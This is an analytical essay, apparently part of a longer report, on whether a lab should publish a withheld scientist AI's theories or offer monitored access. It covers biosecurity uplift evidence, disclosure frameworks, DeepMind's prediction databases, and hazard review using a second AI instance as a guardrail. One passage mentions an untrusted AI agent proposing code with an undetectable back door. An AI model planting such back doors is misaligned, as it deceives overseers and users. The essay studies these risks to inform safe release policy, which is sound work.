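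Technology can remove these barriers, though. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Lynn Eden asks in her introduction to the roundtable whether Ouagrham-Gormley's claims will still hold given newer tools such as CRISPR, which made it much easier to edit genes. In *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader doubts that the barriers will last and disagrees with Ouagrham-Gormley's opposition to restrictions on publication.

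Doubt about how long the need for skilled people will limit misuse matters more for published theories than for monitored access. If hardly anyone can apply a theory today, publishing it may do little harm at first. But the theory will still be public when a machine can do what only a skilled technician can do now.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Nuclear history cannot show whether a model that answers questions would supply some of the missing skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading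 language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

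Results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models also generally got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

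The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. These findings fit the argument that understanding helps people correct errors, but the trial did not test that argument because it gave nobody a new theory.

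The trial is still useful because it measured how much a model's answers add to published explanations for people with little skill. Both groups had the published knowledge of biology, but only one could also ask a model questions. In mid-2025, the answers added little or nothing to the number who finished. Only 6.6% of the novices with published knowledge alone finished, and they worked in a fully equipped laboratory that real attackers would have had to set up themselves.

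The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the low rates they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing those tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The participants were novices, and the models were older than those that produced the findings of 2026. A trained biologist might get much more from a current model, but might also get much more from a theory, and the trial doesn't show which gain would be larger.

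### An invented example

A calculation with invented figures can compare the two kinds of release. Suppose 1,000 people or groups want to use a finding to cause harm. If the laboratory publishes the finding as a theory and 0.1% of them have the skill to apply it, one succeeds. If the laboratory instead offers monitored access to the model, 1% of them (10) get past the checks and 5% of those succeed, so the expected number of successes is 0.5.

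Theory: 1,000 × 0.1% = 1

Access: 1,000 × 1% × 5% = 0.5

On these figures, the theory is twice as hazardous as the model's answers. The result depends on how the share of actors who can apply the theory compares with the share who both get access to the model and succeed with it. The second share is 0.05%, or one actor in 2,000. If fewer than one in 2,000 could apply the theory, publishing it would be safer.

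Now suppose other companies release better AI, which readers can use to work out what the theory implies. The share of readers who can apply it rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the expected number of successes rises from one to 10. The laboratory cannot lower that number by revoking access to its model, because these readers do not need the model.

Better public AI might also help the users of the monitored model. If half of those who got past the checks succeeded, instead of 5%, the expected number of successes through access would rise to five. But the developer could tighten its checks until only 0.1% got through, which would bring the number back to 0.5.

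| Release | Calculation | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, at first | 1,000 × 0.1% | 1 |
| Theory, with better public AI | 1,000 × 1% | 10 |
| Monitored access, at first | 1,000 × 1% × 5% | 0.5 |
| Monitored access, with weaker checks | 1,000 × 5% × 5% | 2.5 |
| Monitored access, with better public AI | 1,000 × 1% × 50% | 5 |
| Monitored access, with better public AI and tighter checks | 1,000 × 0.1% × 50% | 0.5 |
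| Weights, at first, if everyone can run them | 1,000 × 5% | 50 |

Monitored access to the model isn't always safer than publishing the theory. If the checks let through 5% of hostile actors from the start, the expected number of successes is 2.5, compared with one if the theory is published. Tightening the checks later doesn't affect answers that users already have. Monitored access does let the developer respond to what it learns, but this helps little if it doesn't look at its logs.

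The Hong trial cannot give real values for these shares because it tested volunteers on stand-in tasks, not hostile actors with a dangerous finding. The example also treats every success as equally harmful, although a general theory may allow several kinds of attack. It counts successes that would have happened anyway and leaves out everyone who could use the theory for defence.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

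Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers these last two omissions. They wrote it after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics drew on computer security, where coordinated disclosure of software flaws is usual, to argue for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this practice depends on facts about software that may not hold for other knowledge.

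Under the framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether they can understand and apply it. Publication most helps those who can use the finding but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

For defenders, the framework includes the same questions and three more: how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get that solution to everyone who needs it. Publication improves security when it helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so publishing a theory could still be worthwhile even if it harmed security.

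They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A laboratory in a race could object that it can't make that decision for its rivals, and that its own restraint may only delay a release by weeks. This objection is strongest when rivals are known to be close, but if every laboratory relied on it, none would withhold anything.

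A theory might reveal a weakness in a cipher that millions of people use. Some intelligence agencies might already know of the weakness, but most criminals would not, because finding one can take far more expertise than finding an ordinary software flaw. Publishing the theory could therefore reveal the weakness to most attackers. If the publisher included working code, even people with little skill could exploit it.

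Defenders would still be in a fairly strong position. They could often switch to longer keys or another cipher, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Publication would probably favour defenders even if the cipher, unlike HAWK, were already in use, as long as the software's maintainers heard first and had time to replace the cipher.

Ciphers built into hardware are harder to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with physical locks. Many large buildings have a master key that opens every door, and in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive it from the key to a single door. There was no simple, fully effective fix short of giving up the master key, and people would have had to replace locks by hand all over the world. A flaw in the cipher of a device that cannot receive updates would cause the same problem. New ciphers also don't protect messages that an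 attacker has already recorded.

Suppose the theory describes a biological mechanism, such as how a family of viruses escapes the immune system. If it took a scientist AI to find the mechanism, attackers would be unlikely to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Einstein case" for knowledge that only a handful of the world's best scientists could produce. The Goldilocks zone then has no upper limit, because even very capable attackers learn something they could not have found. A scientist AI that outperformed human scientists would routinely produce such knowledge.

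Tacit knowledge would keep many of those attackers from using the mechanism, at least for now. Defenders would also learn something new and might use the theory to design a vaccine, but they may not succeed. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV. Even a good vaccine has to go through trials, manufacturing and delivery to very large numbers of people. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and can start as soon as the theory appears.

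Some mechanisms would help attackers almost exclusively. Shevlane and Dafoe's example from physics is the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, which helps people build a bomb but not a better bunker. The nearest equivalent in biology would be a mechanism that made a pathogen more harmful without suggesting any treatment. But a mechanism that pointed to a quick and cheap treatment might be safer to publish than to withhold.

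These judgements should cover both a finding and what is likely to follow from it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, one objection was that the model's text was hard to steer, so it would be of little use for propaganda. Other researchers soon began to solve that problem. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing a whole strand of research instead of a single paper. This advice applies especially to a general theory, because others will build on it.

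They also suggest that researchers prepare defensive tools and publish those alongside, or instead of, the dangerous parts. A laboratory with a withheld scientist AI could do this better than most, because it could have the model look for countermeasures before anyone else had seen the theory. A replacement for a vulnerable cipher might be ready on the day of publication. The laboratory might also have a promising vaccine design for a pathogen by then, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate the population.

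## How much of a scientist AI's value can published theories deliver?

Outsiders could do a good deal of research with only a scientist AI's published theories, but they would have almost no guardrail for other AI systems. The third use that Bengio and colleagues propose is building safer AI, and how much the theories helped with that would depend on what the model found. If the developer also published precomputed answers, researchers would gain much more, but only in fields where someone can list the useful questions in advance.

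### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers could use a published theory like any other good theory, to interpret their data and design new work. Many laboratories already have simulators for the subjects they study, so they could apply a new theory without the model.

Deciding what to test next would be harder. Bengio and colleagues plan to train a neural network to propose experiments that would best distinguish the remaining theories. The training data would come from the scientist AI, which would pick theories according to their current weights and simulate what each experiment would show if the chosen theory were true. The proposals therefore depend on weights that change with every new result.

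Suppose a laboratory publishes theories A, B and C with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. Experiment 1 succeeds only if A is true, and experiment 2 fails only if C is true. If p is the total weight of the theories that predict success, the expected information from an experiment is:

information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss gives one bit of information, and an experiment whose outcome is already certain gives none. Suppose another group publishes measurements that cut A's weight to 2% and raise B's and C's to 49% each.

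| Experiment | Information with the published weights | Information after the new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (is A true?) | 0.99 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 2 (is C true?) | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bits |

Readers who relied on the published weights would run experiment 1 instead of experiment 2, which would nearly settle the question. Experiment 1 now has a 98% chance of failing and would teach them very little.

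In a case this simple, readers could update the weights themselves by multiplying each weight by the probability of the new data under that theory, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. They could not do this if calculating those probabilities required the inference machine. Updating the weights also would not help if the new data fitted none of the three theories, because readers would then need a new theory. The developer could publish new weights every month, or a ranked list of experiments, but the list might be out of date as soon as someone ran the first experiment on it.

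### Checking another AI's actions

As a guardrail for another AI, a scientist AI would block any proposed action that was too likely to violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. That probability depends on the circumstances, since deleting a folder that would be harmless on a test computer may be disastrous on a hospital's. A published theory could explain how losing medical records harms patients, but the guardrail would still have to work out whether a particular folder contains any before the other AI deletes it. A table of precomputed answers would not help much either, because an agent may take thousands of actions a day in situations that nobody listed beforehand.

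Publications could still help other developers build their own guardrails. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a scientist AI could generate stress tests for an agent before its release and flag dangerous edge cases. A laboratory could publish these tests and edge cases. The researchers also propose adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term. Better theories of how AI systems cause harm might improve these guardrails, although LawZero's safety case would not cover them.

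Query access would be enough for this use, so outsiders don't need the weights. The operator of an agent could send each proposed action to the developer's computers and wait for a verdict. Operators would have to let the developer see what their agents were doing, and the agents would have to stop whenever the service failed. But a laboratory that offered only publications would give up this use entirely, and it is one of the main reasons for building a scientist AI.

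### Helping people build safer AI

Bengio and colleagues want a scientist AI to help answer whether AI agents far more capable than people can be designed to be reliably safe, and if so, how. Some answers would be almost as valuable to readers as to the laboratory. If the model proved that a class of designs could not be made safe, other developers could check the proof and abandon those designs. Publication is especially important here because a safety method protects the public only if the companies building powerful AI use it.

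But the answer may be a probability instead of a proof. Suppose the laboratory publishes a design and reports a 1-in-1,000 chance that the design will fail catastrophically. Outsiders could not easily check that figure without the model, and it might no longer apply once they adapted the design to their own systems. Bengio and colleagues hope for a research path with strong assurances at every step, which would require consulting the model repeatedly.

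Bengio and colleagues prefer a scientist AI for this work because they expect people to be able to trust it. An untrusted agent might propose code with a hidden back door that nobody could detect. Readers of a published design could not ask the model about it, so they would have to trust the laboratory as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a scientist AI, turned into an agent and surrounded by its own guardrails, would be a good starting point for a safer general agent. Outsiders could not do this without a scientist AI of their own.

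### Can people learn what a stronger system knows?

Publishing a theory has little value if even experts cannot absorb it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts could learn concepts from AlphaZero, an AI system that mastered chess by playing against itself without human instruction. AlphaZero does not express its concepts in words, so the researchers devised a method for extracting them from the network. They presented four top grandmasters with positions that exemplified the concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people do not have, and that people can learn it.

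The result is encouraging for published theories, but it comes from only four people, all among the world's best chess players. Solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept is also easier than recognising when the concept applies in a real game, and the study does not show that the grandmasters won more games afterwards. Grandmasters still lose to the best chess programs, because a new concept does not let them calculate as far ahead as a computer.

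The researchers also needed access to AlphaZero to find the concepts. A scientist AI is supposed to state its theories explicitly, which would remove that step if the design works as planned. Its developer could still learn from the teaching method and publish each theory with well-chosen worked examples. Producing many such examples may require access to the model.

### AlphaMissense: answers without the model

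Google DeepMind has published predictions from a model that it withheld. The model, AlphaMissense, predicts the effects of missense variants, single-letter changes in DNA that replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Some of these changes cause diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023) reports that experts had confirmed the effects of only about 0.1% of the 71 million missense variants possible in humans. AlphaMissense classified 89% of the 71 million, 57% as likely benign and 32% as likely to cause disease. DeepMind chose cut-offs that gave 90% precision on variants whose effects were already known.

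DeepMind published the predictions and the code but not the trained weights. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology quotes the scientific paper as saying this was to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". According to Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaMissense*, a copy of the project's documentation, people therefore cannot expect to make new predictions with the code. DeepMind later relaxed the terms for the predictions, which companies have been free to use since March 2024, but it has not released the weights.

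Geneticists have made good use of the table anyway. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory built the predictions into its tool for interpreting variants, as it announced in *New predictions of genetic variant pathogenicity using AlphaFold protein structures*. Researchers have also adjusted the scores for particular genes. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*, a study of a gene linked to breast cancer, found that cut-offs near 0.7 on AlphaMissense's scale of 0 to 1 worked well. With those cut-offs, only 78 of 1,519 variants (5%) had scores too ambiguous to use as evidence. The researchers did not need the model for this, because they could compare its published scores with what they already knew about the gene.

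But they could not ask about anything outside the table, such as two changes in the same protein. A protein of 400 amino acids has 7,600 possible single substitutions (19 alternatives at each position) but about 29 million possible pairs of substitutions. The table also contains no theory. A score of 0.9 means that a variant is probably harmful, but the table has no explanation of what goes wrong in the cell.

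### The AlphaFold database

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind launched the free AlphaFold database with EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute in 2021. The database now holds about 241 million predicted structures, and EMBL reports that more than three million people in over 190 countries have used it.

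Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimated how much AlphaFold's predictions affected research. Only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins they studied had an experimentally solved structure before the database opened. AlphaFold added little for those proteins but supplied the first structure for the rest, so Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed. Papers about the previously unsolved proteins increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers about the others, and by more than 35% by 2024, according to NBER's summary of their work, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

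Scientists went on solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate, often using AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. Hill and Stein also found no sign that early drug research had moved towards proteins with newly predicted structures, although their data were noisy and left out work that companies keep private. They suspect that biologists first have to learn what these proteins do. A scientist AI's theories might help with that, since they would describe causes and effects and not just shapes.

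Another study, of five million publications, patents and protein structures, seems to show a larger effect (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2025), it found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and the report. The two results are compatible, because AlphaFold users can be more productive than their colleagues without the field producing more overall. Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so some of the 40% may reflect who chose to use it.

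Neither study can isolate the value of the database, because DeepMind also released the AlphaFold 2 model for free. The database also needs updating. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* record that one update added about 66 million proteins and removed 39 million to match changes in the catalogue of known proteins. If the model were withheld, outsiders would depend on its developer for these updates.

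### Proofs and molecules

In mathematics, a published proof contains nearly all the value of the result. Checking it may be slow, as it was for the AES attack, but afterwards nobody needs the model that found it, and other mathematicians can reuse the method. Outsiders still lack the model's help with the next problem.

Molecular design is close to the opposite extreme, because much of the value lies in calculations for individual molecules. A theory may identify the forces that matter, but a chemist looking for a drug needs to know whether a particular molecule will bind to its target, dissolve in blood and leave the liver unharmed. A developer can't calculate all the answers in advance. A single molecular skeleton with 10 positions and 100 possible chemical groups at each has 10^20 variants, and a million computers that each assessed one variant per second would need about three million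 years to get through them. With a working model, the chemist can assess only the promising ones. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code, other groups set about replicating the model instead of relying on the paper alone.

Most of biology lies in between. A theory of how a disease develops could suggest a treatment to any competent reader, but predicting how one patient will respond to it may take a lot of computation.

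### Publishing theories with answers

A developer could publish a theory along with answers to the questions people are most likely to ask. The closest example so far is a database that Google DeepMind released in September 2026. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes the database's predictions for all nine billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, including changes in the 98% that does not code for proteins. Each change also has an overall impact score, which draws partly on AlphaMissense, and a breakdown of the biological processes behind the score.

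The breakdown falls far short of a causal theory, but it shows why explanations make answers more useful. In one patient with a severe form of epilepsy, the score pointed to a change in a gene called DNM1. *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* (Kahn, 2026) reports that 69% of the score came from splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins its copy of a gene. The model predicted that the change would lengthen a version of the protein found only in the brain, which explained why earlier blood tests had been inconclusive. Laboratory experiments then confirmed the prediction.

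In a test on cases doctors had already solved, the score ranked the responsible variant among a patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an existing method. DeepMind's head of genomics told reporters that the predictions are less accurate overall than AlphaFold's and that researchers should not treat them as "the universal truth".

| Product | Published answers | Access to the model |
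|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 71 million human missense variants | Code only, weights withheld |
| AlphaFold 2 | About 241 million protein structures | Free |
| AlphaGenome Atlas | Nine billion single-letter changes in human DNA | Free for academic use, commercial access through Google Cloud |

Even the Atlas covers only one change at a time. There are about 4 × 10^19 possible pairs of changes, and storing them in the same detail would take 4.5 billion times as much space. Researchers who suspect that two changes interact can use the AlphaGenome model, which they could not do if DeepMind had withheld it.

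Precomputed answers matter most to people who cannot afford to compute their own. Suppose each answer costs $100 to work out from a published theory. A university group with $10,000 can get 100 answers, while a drug company with $10 million can get 100,000, even though both have the same theory. A free table of answers removes the company's advantage on every question it covers. Jonathan Sebat, a geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that with the Atlas, "We literally can just look up everything". More than a third of the AlphaFold database's users live in low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from Google executives reported in *DeepMind’s AlphaFold Database hits 3 million researchers milestone* (Gülen, 2026).

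A table can also be too large for many of the people it is meant to help. The full Atlas is a petabyte, which would take about three months to download at one gigabit per second. The main table of scores is 88.5 gigabytes (Switzerland Omics, 2026) and would take 12 minutes, and DeepMind also runs a website where researchers can look up individual variants. But the developer still decides which questions to answer and on what terms. Drug companies can use the AlphaFold database for free but will have to pay for the Atlas. A scientist AI's developer might never compute the answers that matter most to patients with rare diseases or to poor countries.

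For questions that no table can cover, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a developer could distill the scientist AI into a narrow model that knows only one field of science. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Releasing the narrow model with the theory would let outsiders ask new questions in that field without giving them the whole scientist AI. If the subject is harmless, the model might be worth releasing even though the developer could not recall it.

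## Can a reviewer foresee what a general theory makes possible?

Someone has to judge whether a theory is harmless before a laboratory publishes it. A reviewer can often foresee a hazard if everything else an attacker would need already exists. If the hazard depends on an invention that nobody has made yet, human reviewers and a scientist AI will probably both miss it. The most important precautions against such hazards are those that still work after publication.

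### Why a hazard can stay hidden

A general theory has far more consequences than anyone can check. For example, the invented theory with 50 yes-or-no variables fits in 200 numbers. A question about it can set each variable to yes, set it to no or leave it open, so readers could ask about 3^50 situations, or roughly 7 × 10^23. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 23 million years.

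Reviewers can avoid most of this work by starting from a list of harms. Given a theory of how viruses escape the immune system, they would ask whether it could help someone make a known virus deadlier or a vaccine useless. This is a sensible way to check for harms that people already fear, but it misses any that nobody thought to list. Reviewers also have to rule out every route to each harm, because an attacker needs only one.

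Even when reviewers ask the right question, working out the answer may take more computing power than they have. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that deducing what follows from known facts can take a great deal of computing, and they do not assume that their Predictor will find every such consequence. A theory could pass review because nobody could run the necessary calculation at the time, even though a laptop might be able to run it ten years later.

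Other consequences depend on discoveries made after the review. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* quotes a standard definition of worrying dual-use research as work that "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something people could misuse to pose a significant threat. That is a fair standard for judging scientists, but it leaves out any theory whose danger depends on a future invention.

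### The combination problem

Two harmless theories can be dangerous together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of theories. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were mathematical, but a laboratory with a scientist AI might one day release as many theories in biology at once. The number of pairs is:

722 × 721 / 2 = 260,281

The table shows how long one reviewer would need at an hour per item, working 2,000 hours a year.

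| What the reviewer examines | Number | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 722 | About 4 months |
| Pairs | 260,281 | About 130 years |
| Groups of three | 62,467,440 | About 31,000 years |

A reviewer who assessed each paper on its own would examine no pairs of papers, except any that happened to come to mind. Suppose every paper is harmless alone and only one pair in 100,000 is hazardous. The release would then contain 2.6 hazardous pairs on average. If the hazards were independent, the chance of at least one would be 93%.

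Most pairs of papers are unrelated, so reviewers could check only pairs from the same field. If the 722 papers fell evenly into 20 fields, there would be about 12,600 such pairs, or 5% of the total. One reviewer could check them in a little over six years, and a team of 20 in four months. But they would miss the combinations that people are least likely to expect. A reviewer who sorted papers by field would not have connected the two fields that OpenAI's unit-distance proof brought together.

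Reviewers also have to consider how each new paper combines with everything already published and with papers that do not exist yet. If the laboratory released another 722 papers the following year, there would be 521,284 pairs with one paper from each year, none of which anyone could have examined at the first review.

### Number theory before public-key cryptography

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy was proud that his subject, number theory, had no military use. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he wrote that no one had yet discovered "any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity", and that it seemed unlikely anyone would for many years.

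In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used number theory to build RSA, a cipher that lets people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. A British government mathematician, Clifford Cocks, had found essentially the same method in 1973, but his employer kept it secret until 1997.

RSA needed little new mathematics. It works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, as an example with small numbers shows. The owner of a key picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, a correspondent cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets back the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret power. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a fast way to factor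 their product on an ordinary computer.

A reviewer in 1940 could have known Euler's theorem and still have had no reason to worry. RSA encryption, which relies on the theorem, also required fast electronic computers and the idea of a key that is safe to publish, and neither existed. RSA now protects bank payments and private messages, as well as the communications of armies and criminals. The US government regulated the export of strong encryption as a munition into the 1990s, but few people would say that mathematicians should have kept number theory secret. A reviewer who had foreseen only the military use might have suppressed a mostly beneficial discovery.

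### The mousepox experiment

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a much deadlier form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, they were trying to make a virus that would control mouse populations by causing infertility, and had added a gene that affects the immune system. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox or had recently been vaccinated. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the concern that the same change to smallpox might let it escape the human vaccine.

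The researchers had considered something like this outcome, although people often cite the experiment as a complete surprise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* records that the researchers told reviewers beforehand that the work might produce a virus lethal to the mice. They thought this unlikely because they expected the animals' genetic resistance to protect them. An institutional committee and a national one reviewed the proposal. According to Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, neither raised any issue beyond routine containment.

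Jackson also said that four earlier papers had described the same kind of change making a related virus more lethal. Müllbacher and Lobigs (2001), in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, argued that the result was foreseeable, though they accepted that the effects of modifying a virus are generally hard to predict. They were writing after the result was known, when it is easier to pick out the papers that mattered. Still, the reviewers had been told of the possibility and did not pursue it, which suggests that their problem was not a lack of information.

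The reviewers underestimated a hazard when they approved the experiment, but the researchers knew what they had found when they chose to publish it. They had consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the finding. The government did not object either, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, partly because it thought another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

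*Pandemic influenza viruses* (Wain-Hobson, 2013) argued that scientists should stop doing dangerous experiments on influenza viruses because they cannot predict the results. An equivalent rule for a scientist AI would forbid publishing any general theory in certain fields. Reviewers would no longer have to foresee what each theory makes possible, but the rule would also block theories that lead to vaccines and treatments, and someone would still need foresight to choose the fields.

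### The discovery of fission

Nuclear fission is the best-known case of scientists seeing a hazard quickly. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Within days, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split, and calculated that each split released enormous energy for a single atom.

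Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared on 6 January 1939. On 25 January, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to a financier that the discovery might lead to atomic bombs. He saw this quickly because he had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had been looking for an element that could sustain one. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the reaction would grow. By spring, experiments in Paris and New York had shown that uranium did release extra neutrons.

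Even this foresight was incomplete. Niels Bohr, a leading physicist, doubted that a bomb was practical because it would require separating a rare form of uranium on an enormous scale. Fission had also gone unnoticed for more than four years after Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium in 1934 and thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but few people took the idea seriously.

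Szilard's warning also came 19 days after publication. A review before publication would have caught the hazard only if the reviewers had included Szilard or someone else who was thinking about chain reactions. Physicists later tried to keep related results secret, but the discovery was already public.

### What made the difference

| Finding | What was missing when it was published | When someone saw the danger |
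|---|---|---|
| Number theory | Electronic computers and the idea of a public key | More than 30 years after Hardy's remark |
| Mousepox result | Nothing essential to seeing the danger | Before the experiment, as an unlikely outcome |
| Fission | A measurement of the extra neutrons | Within 19 days |

Whether a reviewer can foresee a finding's uses depends more on how much remains to be discovered than on how general the finding is. Szilard needed only one measurement to complete an idea he already had, but a reader of Hardy's work would have had to anticipate new kinds of machine and cipher. Foresight also depends on who reads the finding. The committees that approved the mousepox experiment had been told of the danger and did not act, while one well-prepared reader was enough to see what the fission result made possible.

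A scientist AI's theories could resemble any of these cases. Reviewers would most easily catch a theory that completes something attackers already want. A theory that opened a new subject would be more like number theory, and its hazards might not appear until decades after the review. We can't estimate how often review fails from three famous cases, because people remember the discoveries that turned out to matter and forget the many that never harmed anyone.

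### Asking a second scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose using a second instance of the scientist AI as a guardrail on the first. It would estimate whether showing people the first one's answer might cause harm or break an ethical rule, but would not change the answer. The laboratory could use the same check on theories.

The 2026 version of the design measures how much a release would add to the risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

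rise in log-odds = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

If withholding a theory leaves a 1% chance of an epidemic and releasing it raises that chance to 2%, the odds go from 1 to 99 to 2 to 98, and the log-odds rise by 0.70. With a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory would withhold the theory.

This check could improve on human review. At one second per question, the second instance could assess all 260,281 pairs of papers in three days, and a thousand copies could assess every group of three in about 17 hours. It would not have to sort the papers by field first. It could also estimate the probability of a danger that people had mentioned only in passing. If the mousepox committees had received an estimate of 10% instead of the word "unlikely", they might have asked more questions. No one has yet shown that any AI can forecast such harms well, so these benefits are hypothetical.

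The check could fail because the second instance only approximates the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which measures the height of each place visited but can't show whether any peaks were missed. They suggest putting a margin of error around each estimate and using a stricter threshold when the margin is wide. This helps when the system has roughly estimated a danger, but not when it has never considered it. A second instance of the same model would probably have the same gaps as the first, so human experts or a different model would provide a more independent check.

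Future tools are harder to account for. The second instance can predict only what the available data support, so a system trained on everything known in 1940 would probably not have predicted RSA. It might have estimated a 20% chance that someone would find a military use for number theory within 50 years, but it would probably have given similar estimates for many other branches of mathematics. A laboratory that acted on such estimates would have to withhold results in nearly all of these branches or in none.

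The threshold depends on people's values as well as on the forecast, as these invented figures show.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision with a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 | Release |

The rule blocks a theory that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm and allows one that adds a 1 in 10 chance. That could be reasonable if the rare harm is a pandemic and the common one is a minor fraud, but not if both are pandemics. People would have to define each harm and choose a threshold for it.

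The total risk can also grow even if each release stays below the threshold. Suppose each of 722 theories raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, far below the threshold, and the effects add up. The chance of catastrophe would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 74. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a developer could set a budget for the total and divide it among releases. But a total budget of 0.6 would allow each theory about 0.0008, which is probably much smaller than the error in any estimate.

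The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. If publishing a theory made an epidemic less likely, as the Australian government thought might be true of the mousepox result, the comparison could count that. But it would leave out other benefits, such as a cure for a common cancer, even if the theory raised the risk of an epidemic only slightly. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

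Finally, a useful warning would itself be dangerous. Reviewers given only a high estimate of the risk could not tell whether to believe it, so they would want to know how someone might misuse the theory. That explanation could amount to a plan for an attack, and the laboratory would have to guard it more closely than the theory.

### Precautions when foresight fails

A laboratory could delay publication and use the time to look for hazards. A month might have been enough for fission, if the right physicist had seen the result, but no practical delay would have been enough for number theory. Waiting is more useful if the laboratory has its model work out the theory's consequences, since outsiders with better tools will eventually do the same. But a rival may publish first, and patients may be waiting for a treatment the theory could make possible.

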